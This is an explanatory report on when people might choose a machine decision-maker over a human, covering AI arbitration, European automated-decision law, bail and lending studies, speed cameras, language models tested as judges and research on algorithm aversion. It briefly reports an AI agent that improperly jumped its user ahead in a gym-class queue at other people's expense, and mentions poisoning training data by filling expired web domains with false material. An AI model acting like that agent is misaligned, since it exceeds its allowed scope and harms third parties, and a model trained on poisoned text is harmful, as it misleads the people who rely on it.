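# When people should be allowed to choose a machine decision-maker over a human

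## What does it mean to choose a machine decision-maker?

A machine decision-maker is a computer system that decides a matter about a person, or whose output a human issues as their own decision with little change. It may be a one-page scoring rule or a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Banks, employers, welfare offices and hospitals use such systems, and courts and arbitration bodies have begun to. Most of the law on the subject protects people who want a human to decide their case. A smaller and newer body of writing concerns people who would rather have a machine decide.

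Suppose a client owes a builder 15,000 dollars for a kitchen and refuses to pay, saying the tiling is crooked. The contract, invoices, photographs and emails are on file. The builder can send the file to a machine and have an answer next week, or wait several months for a person to read the same papers. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (the senior civil judge of England and Wales), Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026) expects litigants to face this kind of choice. He argued that once machines prove as reliable as judges, people may well choose a decision in minutes, at little or no cost, over a wait of months or years.

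A milder version, in which a human arbitrator still issues the award, is already available. In November 2025 AAA-ICDR (2025), the American Arbitration Association together with its international division, opened an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Claims are capped at either 25,000 or 50,000 dollars; Vos could not establish which. In the association's early tests, cases ended 20–25% sooner and cost at least 35% less. That is a real saving, but the time saved is much less than the difference between waiting a week and waiting several months.

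### A score, a draft and an untouched outcome

People use the phrase "machine decision" for three different arrangements, and the builder would be agreeing to something different in each.

In some cases the machine supplies a score and a human decides. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who reads an AI system's assessment of a customer's credit and then decides whether to lend. The employee may know things the score leaves out, and can lend despite a low score.

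In others, such as the AI arbitrator, the machine writes the whole decision and a human signs it. Both sides submit their claims and evidence, and confirm that the system has summarised them correctly. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues it as the final, binding award. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties do not see the machine's draft, so the builder could not tell how much the arbitrator had changed.

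Finally, some decisions are made without human involvement. The online marketplace eBay settles most disputes between its buyers and sellers this way. Vos repeated a claim that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, each within 24 hours and 90% of them without human intervention. Data protection lawyers call this a solely automated decision, meaning one in which no human plays a meaningful part.

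The word "meaningful" matters in that definition because a person can sign off on a machine's decision without influencing it. Lee Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, a study of the European rules then in force, argued that a decision can formally belong to a person and still count as solely automated if nobody actively assessed the machine's result before it became official. On this reading, the test is whether the person who signs had any real influence on the result, whatever their job title. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* explains that officials lose this influence when they lack the time, context or skill to reach their own view, or when they follow the computer because doing so shifts the blame.

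Vos said the line between machine-made and machine-assisted judgments is the problem he finds most difficult. Because a machine can advise a judge far faster than the judge can check the advice, he predicted that a judge given 1,000 recommendations will end up approving them. He offered no measurements, but the arbitration scheme could supply some. When the association answered questions about the scheme, it gave figures for speed and cost but not for how often its arbitrators alter a draft. If they alter many drafts, the builder is getting a human decision made with a machine's help, but if they alter almost none, a machine is deciding the case, whatever the award looks like, and the builder ought to know that before agreeing.

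### Four facts on which the choice turns

Whatever the arrangement, it matters who chooses. Under the AAA scheme both parties must agree, and if either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The scheme is therefore opt-in, meaning that a human decides unless people actively choose the machine. It also gives the client a veto. A client who owes money gains from delay, and so may refuse the quicker procedure for reasons unrelated to its quality. But if the builder could choose alone, the client would lose a human decision because of the builder's preference. In a dispute with two sides, then, one person's freedom to have the machine conflicts with the other's right to a human decision, meaning the legal or moral claim to have a human, and not only a machine, decide one's case.

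For loans, benefits and taxes, an institution commonly picks the system for everybody. Christian Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, mentions the risk-management software that tax authorities use to select addresses for closer examination. German tax law keeps the software's workings secret, since people who understood them could evade it. Taxpayers get no choice about its use, and giving them one would defeat its purpose.

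The builder and the client could agree to use a machine when they sign the contract, or after a dispute over the tiles has begun. The advantage of agreeing early is that neither knows who will be claiming against whom, so neither can pick a decision-maker to suit a particular case. But they also don't know what the dispute will be about, and one of them may well have written the clause while the other only skimmed it. Once the dispute has begun, the builder knows the sum and the evidence, and can judge whether the case depends on a person hearing the story. But the builder may also need the money that month, so it is not obvious which choice is freer.

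Choosing a machine decision-maker can also mean giving up a protected right, which lawyers call a waiver. How much a person waives varies widely. A builder who uses the AI arbitrator gives up live witnesses, but a human still signs the decision. If no human is involved in the outcome, the builder also loses the chance that someone will notice that the case does not fit the form. Vos raised the possibility of keeping a final appeal to a human judge in every case, which would greatly reduce what people waive.

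People who lose out from a machine's decision often don't know it. Bygrave imagined somebody who asks a bank's fully automated service about a loan and receives an offer that seems fair. The applicant is satisfied, but the program ignored details of their life that would have led the bank to lend more, on better terms. Satisfaction with the decision is therefore a poor test of whether the person was right to choose the machine.

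What the choice means also depends on whether it can be undone. Changing one's mind is easy before the result. Afterwards it requires human review, by a person with the power to alter the machine's decision. For a rejected loan applicant this is nearly all gain, and the bank pays for it. It suits the builder's case less well, because whoever loses will ask for a review. If the client can reject the machine's award and start again before a human, the builder has waited a week and still has no money. Both sides choose the procedure partly because they want a final decision, so an AAA award is binding, even though the loser may come to regret the choice.

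This report concerns who decides about a person, which is a separate question from handing one's own decisions to software. Vos cited an Australian newspaper report about an AI agent, a program that acts on its user's behalf, which improperly moved its user up the queue for gym classes. The user had delegated his own chore, and the problem was what the agent did to other people and who should answer for it. A builder who asks a chatbot whether to accept a settlement, as Vos says nearly every litigant now does before seeing a lawyer, is also getting help with their own decision. The builder can ignore the chatbot's advice, whereas an award binds both sides.

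### From a right to a human towards a right to a machine

The law first treated machine decisions as a danger. In the 1970s a news report revealed that the French government planned to link everything it held on each citizen through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI. The scandal led to a data protection law in 1978. As Djeffal recounts, French legislators had also looked at the "crime coefficients" then in use in the United States. They feared that decisions would lose their "humane character" and that officials would hide behind the computer, though they conceded that human decisions were fallible too. The statute barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile, even in part. It barred public authorities and private firms only from relying on such a profile alone, so a bank could use a score as long as a human had a share in the decision.

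European law took up the French idea, but the successive drafts, which Djeffal reprints, differ on whether people may choose a machine. The European Commission's 1990 proposal gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on an automated profile. In 1992 the European Parliament proposed an exception for anyone who "has requested or given his consent to such assessment", which would plainly cover a person who asks for the machine. The Commission rejected consent as an exception, and the Data Protection Directive of 1995 left it out.

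This did not stop machines from making decisions. Bygrave pointed out that the directive only required member states to give people a right to object. Someone who never objected could therefore get a machine's decision without having chosen it, and someone who wanted a machine's decision had no provision to invoke. The Commission's 2012 draft restored consent, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, restricts solely automated decisions with serious effects but makes an exception for explicit consent, among others.

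The United States addressed the issue later, in a nonbinding document. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden, set out five principles for automated systems that could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. One was that people should be able to opt out "in favor of a human alternative, where appropriate". Whether this was appropriate would depend on reasonable expectations in the context, broad accessibility and protecting the public from especially harmful effects. The *Blueprint* also said that a human should consider any adverse or high-risk decision in areas such as criminal justice, employment, education and health. It carries a disclaimer that it is not government policy. The situation it describes is the reverse of the builder's, because the machine is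 the default and the person has to act to reach a human.

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, a 2024 essay in The Regulatory Review, the University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese discusses Aziz Huq's argument that no general principle supports a right to a human decision. Coglianese predicts that calls for such a right may fade, and that in some areas people will instead demand "a moral or legal right to machine decisions" where those are better than human ones. He reasons that people already like automation in commerce, and that many would like it in government too, since some human-run agencies treat claimants perfunctorily or keep them waiting for years.

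The prediction is cautious, and the commercial evidence for it is thin. Coglianese notes that customers who have used eBay's automated dispute tool are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. But they may be returning because the tool fixed their problem quickly, and a quick human might have pleased them just as much. The point about delay seems stronger. A claimant who has waited two years for a hearing may reasonably care more about getting an answer than about who gives it.

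Orly Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, went further. Hundreds of bills and orders seek to restrict AI, she observed, and virtually none would require it even where it has proved safer or more consistent than people. She proposed "automation rights", which she defined as "the right to demand and the duty to deploy" AI wherever it outperforms humans. To decide when it does, she would compare machine and human on six points:

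1. current performance on the outcomes wanted, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed;
2. the capacity to handle large numbers of cases, and so to give more people access;
3. opacity, and how well each can explain itself;
4. how easily others can trace and detect failures;
5. the prospects for learning and improvement;
6. the rules on liability.

The list is useful because its questions apply to humans as well as machines. A human arbitrator's reasoning is also partly hidden, and a builder who cannot afford arbitration gets nothing from its quality. But the list is harder to apply than Lobel's examples suggest. One example is aviation, where aircraft that fly only a thousand feet apart vertically must use the autopilot. Everybody agrees on what a good flight is, whereas the builder and the client disagree about what the right outcome would be, and there may be no independent answer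 against which to score a human or machine arbitrator.

More important for the question of choice, the six points leave out the person's own wishes. Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide, and she treats this as irrational and something the law should help correct. Her proposal would in some circumstances forbid human intervention. A right to demand the machine gives the builder more options, but a duty to deploy it can take the choice away from both the builder and the client.

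Vos focuses on consent, whereas Lobel focuses on performance. Vos accepts machine-made judgments for people who have freely agreed to them with full information, and wants an urgent debate on where to draw the lines. New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (February 2026) reported that he thinks one of the questions needing an early answer is when a person or a business should be able to give that consent.

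## When is a machine less biased than a human?

Human decisions can be both biased and noisy. Bias is error that leans consistently one way, for example against one group. Noise is unwanted scatter, as when two judges decide the same case differently. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges who had received their cases at random. A fixed scoring rule removes this noise because it always gives the same file the same score. But the rule may itself be biased, and then it will be biased in every case.

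### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

A judge who sets bail decides, in effect, whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a program on past cases to predict how defendants would behave if released, then estimated what would have happened if the program had chosen whom to jail. With the same number of people in jail, missed court dates would have fallen by up to 24.7% and other crime by 11.1%, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Alternatively, the courts could have jailed about 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that the program could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

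These are simulations because researchers can't count every mistake directly. They can see whether a released defendant turns up for trial, but not whether a jailed defendant would have, or whether an applicant refused by a bank would have repaid the loan. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides* suggests that this imbalance may push deciders towards harshness, presumably because a judge can be embarrassed by wrongly releasing a defendant but not by wrongly jailing one. Researchers also can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, since the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the file.

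Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by comparing judges who received cases at random but differed in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Because both draw from the same pool, the lenient judge's releases should include about ten people whom the strict judge would have jailed, and the records show how they behaved. This method doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers had to try different assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

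The comparison also showed that the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk instead of working down from the most dangerous. The judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor and jailed low-risk people accused of something serious.

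Another program, trained only to imitate the judges, reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a program copies whatever the judges have in common, including any shared prejudice, but leaves out the random variation in their decisions. Some of its advantage may come from removing that variation, so a machine exactly as prejudiced as the judges could still get better overall results. It would also apply the prejudice more consistently to defendants from groups that judges treat badly.

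Later work has narrowed the result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan (2024), using the same data with weaker assumptions, estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing human decisions was clearly better where those mistakes occurred, but whether replacing all of them was better depended on how one weighs a needless jailing against a missed court date.

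Courts don't use the program that beat the judges, either. Most of the scores in use come from older and simpler statistics, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working example of modern machine learning in the field, at the Pennsylvania parole board. When one defendant went on to offend or miss court and another did not, the pretrial scores that courts use rank the first as riskier about 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) tested the Public Safety Assessment, a real instrument that adds up points for nine factors. Its recommendations misclassified more defendants than unaided judges did and were needlessly harsh in calling for cash bail. Judges often overrule such scores, and this may do little harm.

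### What counts as unbiased

Suppose police will rearrest 50 of every 100 younger defendants and 20 of every 100 older ones. A risk score flags 50 of the younger defendants and 20 of the older ones as high risk. In both groups, 60% of those flagged are later rearrested (30 younger and 12 older defendants), and 60% of those later rearrested had been flagged. The score looks even-handed by both measures. But it also flags 20 of the 50 younger defendants who are not rearrested, or 40%, compared with 8 of the 80 older defendants who are not rearrested, or 10%.

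Better programming could not fix this, because no imperfect score can equalise all of these measures at once when the underlying rates differ between groups. Most studies of criminal risk scores check only whether a flag means the same thing in each group. A review of 11 such studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found the scores about equally valid across racial groups in general, though three studies found them less valid for defendants of colour. A harmless young defendant choosing between a score and a judge needs the 40% figure, which studies report less often. The example also matters for race. Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white defendants, so a score that uses age and ignores race can still flag harmless Black defendants more often than harmless white ones.

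### Lending without risk

Bias in lending is easier to detect when lenders don't have to predict who will repay. In 2020 the United States government launched the Paycheck Protection Program, which sent more than 800 billion dollars to small businesses through private lenders during the pandemic. The government set the size of each loan as a share of payroll and guaranteed it in full, so a lender lost nothing if the borrower failed. But many lenders had far more applications than they could process, so they had to choose whom to serve.

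*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) compared lenders that had automated their lending with lenders that had not. Online "fintech" lenders, the most automated, made 26.5% of their loans to Black-owned firms, compared with 6.2% for the four largest banks and 3.3% for small banks.

Those shares alone are weak evidence of prejudice at banks. Cheap processing makes small loans worthwhile, and an online lender needs no branch in the neighbourhood, so fintech firms would have reached more Black-owned businesses even if no bank employee was prejudiced. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than others to borrow from a fintech lender. Controlling for loan size, location, industry and similar facts reduced the difference to 12.1 points. Most of the gap therefore reflected which businesses lenders could serve at a profit.

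Two further tests look more directly at the effect of human decisions. The first compared small banks that began sending their applications to an outside software company partway through the program with similar banks that did not. The share of loans going to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points more at the banks that switched, from a starting share of 4.4%, and the difference was still 4.3 points after the controls. The second used about 280,000 completed applications from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent them to lenders almost at random and gave applicants no say. Black-owned firms did as well as other firms when their applications went to fintech lenders. When their applications went to conventional lenders, they were 3.9 points less likely to get a loan from that lender and 5.8 points more likely to get no loan at all.

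Automation also made more difference in places with more hostility towards Black people, as measured by racially biased Google searches and tests of prejudice, among other things. Branch networks and the cost of a small loan don't easily explain this, and the simplest reading is that some employees were giving Black-owned firms lower priority.

The authors inferred most owners' race from names and locations, although the results held among owners who had stated their race. One author works for Ocrolus, a company that processes financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. The larger limitation is that the software only checked payrolls and moved applications along, whereas on an ordinary loan the lender's software uses records of past borrowers to predict who will repay. The benefit of removing a prejudiced clerk is no evidence of how good those predictions are.

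### Cameras and police officers

*The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, June 2024) compared speed cameras with police in Chicago. The researchers used mobile phone data from 46 million trips to work out the racial mix of drivers on each road, and compared it with over 700,000 camera tickets and around 650,000 police stops, according to the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024). On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but accounted for about 70% of the police stops, the researchers wrote in the Chicago Defender's *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*. On roads where half were white, white drivers made up less than 20% of the stops.

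The gap is large, but the comparison is rough. The trips date from 2020 and the tickets from 2019, and traffic may have changed in between. Officers stop people for many driving offences, while speed cameras record only speeding. Most importantly, a group's share of drivers may differ from its share of speeders.

*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used phone location data to measure the speed of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely than white drivers to receive a citation. A summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago suggested that speed cameras could reduce this selective enforcement, but warned that the findings might not extend beyond Lyft's drivers or Florida. The study is strong evidence about bias in policing, but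 only indirect evidence that cameras would be less biased, because it did not test them.

The direction of bias in police stops also differs between cities. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compared speeding stops with actual driving in ten American cities. After adjusting for how people drove, it found that police in Mesa made more stops in areas with more non-white residents, while police in Houston made more in areas with more white residents. Cameras would therefore correct different disparities in different cities.

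Chicago's cameras did not produce equal results either. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* found that Black drivers were more likely to get a camera ticket whatever the share of white drivers on the road. Two professors had told the city by April 2020 that the cameras sent most tickets to mainly Black ZIP codes, according to ProPublica's *Chicago's Race-Neutral Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most*. A camera measures every passing car the same way, but officials decide which roads have cameras. A driver who chose the camera over the officer would escape the officer's prejudice but would still have no say in where the city puts its cameras.

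### Judges and language models

Bias is harder to study in courts than on roads because no instrument can measure whether a ruling is correct. Experimenters instead write a case in which they think the law is clear, then alter facts that ought not to matter. Posner and Saran (2026) circulated the first of two such tests in January 2025, in *Judge AI*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that an earlier experiment had put to 31 United States federal judges and 91 law students. In some versions the defendant regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, while in others he ridiculed the court. Separately, the judges and the model received an earlier ruling that pointed towards either upholding or reversing the conviction.

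Like the students, GPT-4o followed the earlier ruling and ignored the defendant's character. The judges did roughly the opposite. The difference was largest when the defendant was sympathetic and the earlier ruling favoured upholding the conviction. The model upheld it in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it only about 40% of the time.

I would not put much weight on the 40%, since 31 judges spread over four versions of a case leaves very few in each. The trial judgment alone ran to about 164,000 words, so the model read its own summaries of the longest documents. It also showed some tendency to uphold convictions even when the earlier ruling pointed the other way. Its 100 runs are repeated answers from a single decider, so they are hard to compare with the decisions of 31 people with different lives. Remorse might also have some bearing on what the defendant had intended, in which case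 the judges were not wrong to consider it.

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary dispute. It repeated, with GPT-5, an experiment in which 61 federal judges had considered a car crash. A severely injured passenger had suffered $750,000 of harm beyond her financial losses. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, and the only question was which state's law applied. Judges assigned to Wyoming had to use the law of the place where the accident happened. Judges assigned to South Dakota had a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to mean the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 gave the answer the designers counted as correct in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time.

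Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party, but the judges did seem to dislike the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases when the law, as the designers read it, called for it in 46%. The shortfall was larger under South Dakota's loose standard (17 percentage points) than under Wyoming's rule (8 points). This is bias in the sense of error that leans one way. The driver would have had to pay a good part of the larger sum himself, so whenever the rule pointed to Kansas, he should have preferred GPT-5 and his injured passenger should have preferred a human.

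It is debatable whether the judges erred at all. Posner and Saran think South Dakota's standard leaves room to depart from the law of the parties' home state, which would make some of the "errors" legitimate judgment. They also note that the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, about a year after the judges took part, because it infringed the right to a jury trial, so the judges were evidently not alone in their discomfort with the cap. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?", pointing out that they also apply rules rigidly.

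In the first section's dispute over crooked tiles, I suspect the answer is less obvious than Posner's question implies. The builder has a contract and invoices and may want a decision-maker who applies them strictly, but the client thinks the contract's terms are unfair and may want one who would hesitate to enforce them.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of the judges' sentences as its benchmark, because nobody knows the correct sentence. Every language model came closer to that average than the judges did. This is good evidence that the models were less noisy, but almost no evidence about whether they were less biased, because an average smooths out the differences between judges and keeps any bias they share. If most of the judges punish one group too harshly, the average will also be too harsh on that group, and a model can score well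 by matching it.

### How old bias gets into a new machine

The Florida estimate illustrates how a machine can pick up prejudice without any programmer intending it. Suppose two groups of 10,000 drivers speed equally often, but police cite 1,000 drivers in the white group and, at the lower end of the estimate, 1,240 in the other. If an insurer trains a program to predict citations, the program will rate the second group 24% riskier. Its predictions will match next year's citations because the same police are still writing the tickets. Insurance premiums typically rise after a citation, as the Becker Friedman Institute notes, so the officers' bias ends up raising the second group's premiums.

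Deleting race from the program's inputs does not remove the bias, because a ZIP code or a person's age can stand in for race. Deleting a characteristic can even do harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that programs that ignore sex may overestimate the risk that women will reoffend, because they treat women as though they were men. Choosing carefully what the program predicts helps more. Rearrest depends on where police patrol, but a court records a missed hearing no matter who misses it, so a score that predicts missed hearings is based on less biased records.

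Hiring has the same problem in a worse form. A program trained on a firm's past hires learns which candidates the managers liked. If the managers overlooked good candidates from one group, the firm has no record of those candidates' work that could correct the program, just as courts have no record of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Large language models learn from a vast amount of text, which makes their biases harder to trace. Posner and Saran tested seven more models on their car crash case. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, but several others made errors. Two of Meta's Llama models and the older GPT-4o avoided the damages cap much as the judges had, possibly because so much legal writing treats caps as unjust. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the parties' home state every time, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. It scored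 50%, about the same as the judges, but its errors came entirely from bias, while the judges were also inconsistent.

An outsider may be able to bias a model deliberately. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* described research by Google staff on people who buy expired web domains, for as little as 60 dollars, and fill them with false material that later ends up in a model's training data.

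One can audit a language model for hiring or lending by sending it the same CV or loan file twice, changing only the name or some other sign of race or sex. Any consistent difference in the answers is bias. The sympathy experiments use the same method, with a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in the other, but an unbiased result there does not show that a model is unbiased in hiring or lending. In the car crash case, the judge had briefs from both sides and a rule that settled the matter. A recruiter who asks a model to rank forty CVs for "potential" gives it no rule, and both the judges and some of the models strayed further when the law was loose.

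An audit like this can show that a model prefers some names to others, but an applicant choosing between the model and a recruiter also needs to know what recruiters do with the same CVs. The Lendio comparison is more useful for such a choice than an audit of either side alone, because similar applications went to both.

### Two groups and two deciders

Suppose people in two groups of equal size, A and B, bring valid claims. Human deciders recognise 80% of A's claims but only 60% of B's. The machine recognises 72% of each group's claims.

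| Arrangement | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide every claim | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| The machine decides every claim | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Each group picks its better decider | 80% | 72% | 76% |
| Each group picks its worse decider | 72% | 60% | 66% |

Moving everyone to the machine raises the average by 2 points and ends the gap between the groups. B gains 12 points and A loses 8, so a valid claimant from A has grounds for complaint. Free choice looks better still, since A keeps human decision-makers, B takes the machine, and nobody with a valid claim is worse off than before. But A still does better by 8 points, so an official who cares most about equal treatment might reasonably prefer the machine for everybody.

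The 76% average also depends on people choosing correctly. Let p be the share of each group that picks the decider who is better for that group. Group A's rate is then 72 + 8p, group B's is 60 + 12p, and the average is 66 + 10p. Choice beats the humans-only arrangement when p is above 40% and the machine-only arrangement when p is above 60%. If people choose by tossing a coin, the average is 71%, which is worse than assigning everyone to the machine. People who pick the machine because they expect human bias will raise the average only if they are right about both the bias and the machine.

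The table includes valid claims that succeed but leaves out invalid claims that succeed, which the other party has to pay. Suppose each group brings 1,000 valid claims and 1,000 invalid ones, and that humans wrongly grant 10% of the invalid claims while the machine wrongly grants 20%. Compared with humans deciding everything, free choice lets 120 more valid claims through. But people with invalid claims can choose too, and they will all want the machine, so 200 more invalid claims also get through. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to pay an invalid claim. In the builder's case the client would have to pay, which is another reason to let the client refuse the machine.

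The rates are also averages, which may not match any individual's chances. The 60% for group B might be an average of one judge who recognises 90% of valid claims and another who recognises 30%, and a claimant who knew which judge they would get would choose very differently from one who didn't. A member of B with an unusually well-documented claim might do better with either judge than with the machine. People would need error rates for cases like their own, but these are scarce even for criminal risk scores, which researchers have studied for decades. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found very few studies that check whether about 10% of the people given a 10% risk go on to offend.

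## Do people distrust algorithms or prefer them?

People seldom know how often a human or a machine gets cases like theirs wrong, so anyone choosing between the two will rely largely on impressions. Psychologists have studied these impressions for decades and reported two opposite tendencies. In algorithm aversion, people reject an algorithm even when it does as well as a human or better. In algorithm appreciation, people give advice more weight when they believe it came from an algorithm. Repeated experiments support both findings, and much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what researchers asked people to do.

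### Watching a machine make mistakes

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reported that formulas predicted better than human experts, and the experts did not believe it. For a long time, the evidence that people distrust algorithms was mostly stories like this one. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used five experiments to test one possible cause, that people lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

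In the first experiment, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They predicted how well real past students had done, as a percentile of the class, from test scores, interview ratings and similar data. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw the model's results on 15 students, some got feedback on their own 15 predictions, some saw both and some saw neither. Each then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions for ten more students or on the model's.

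The model's predictions were off by about 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by about 27, so betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing a human's larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

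Their confidence ratings suggest how this happened. Participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. Among those who had watched the model, the ratings were 2.49 and 2.60. Watching the model left people with about equally low confidence in both, and most people who were equally confident in the two chose the human.

One of the five experiments is closer to a litigant's position than the others because it had people choose between the model and a stranger. People were still less willing to bet on the model after watching it perform, but they bet on it more often than people choosing between the model and their own judgment. Part of what looks like distrust of machines is probably attachment to one's own opinion, and litigants can't decide their own cases.

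Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for a remedy in their 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants could choose to use a model's predictions, and were told that these missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share who chose the model was 32% when they had to accept its predictions unchanged and 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

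A later experiment with 816 people reduced how much they could change the model's predictions. When participants could not change them at all, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could change each prediction by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. Two percentiles is a very small change, and the people allowed that much changed predictions by only 1.3 on average. They also predicted better than the group that could not make changes, because more of them used the model.

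For an employer who wants forecasters to use a good model, this is an easy fix. It is more worrying when people are agreeing to let a machine decide about them, because it suggests that they will accept a token say over the result about as readily as a substantial one. In the arbitration scheme described in the first section, the builder and the client are asked to confirm the system's summary of their claims. That may make them more willing to take part, whether or not their corrections ever change an award. The experiments did not test this directly, because they let the people making the forecasts adjust them, not the people the forecasts were about.

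### Taking an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency by measuring something else. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The researchers calculated how far each person had moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you guess that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, and the advice is 163. If you revise your guess to 152, you have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so you gave it a weight of 0.45. If you revise your guess to 149, you gave it a weight of 0.30.

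In the first experiment, 202 participants estimated a man's weight and all received the same advice of 163 pounds. He weighed 164. Those told that the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45 in their estimates, compared with 0.30 for those told that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm only averaged the guesses. The pattern was similar when people predicted the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and even when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). When the researchers asked 119 academics, mostly recruited through a society for the study of judgment, to predict the attraction result, the academics on average expected people to favour the human advice.

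Logg and colleagues did not think they had refuted the earlier work, because their participants never saw the algorithm fail. In the 2015 experiments, too, people who had not seen any results either preferred the model to the human or were indifferent. On this reading, many people start out neutral or favourable towards algorithms and think less of them after seeing mistakes.

Two experiments that used nearly the same task allow a rough comparison. In both, people recruited online ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and could rely on a model's estimates instead of their own. Logg and colleagues gave no information about the model's record, and 66% of participants chose it. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants that the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average, and 47% of those who could not alter its estimates chose it. The experiments also differed in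 the bonuses and the number of predictions, so we can't attribute the whole 19-point difference to the information about error. Still, the difference raises a problem for informed consent. Telling people the machine's true error rate but not the human's might lead them to choose the human even when the human is worse.

People's preference also depends on which human they have in mind. In most of the appreciation experiments, the human adviser was another participant or a crowd of them. Unsurprisingly, 88% of people preferred a model built by "experienced transportation analysts" to a random stranger's guess about airports. A trained judge is a stronger competitor. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's.

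### Capability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) in Psychological Bulletin, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It tested the idea that people favour AI only when they think both that the AI is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not call for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives the examples of forecasting a product's sales and working out the period of a painting.

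Where both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27, and otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50. These figures are in units of Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score for AI is higher than about 61% of the scores for humans in the first case and about 31% in the second. Both tendencies are moderate, and many people have the opposite preference in each case.

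The supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation?* gives separate results for each of the four possible combinations. The figures below exclude eight outliers, and the last column shows the range where results from about 80% of comparable new studies should fall.

| How people see the task | Average d (positive favours AI) | Range for new studies |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, no personal treatment needed | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
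| AI more capable, personal treatment needed | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment needed | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, no personal treatment needed | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

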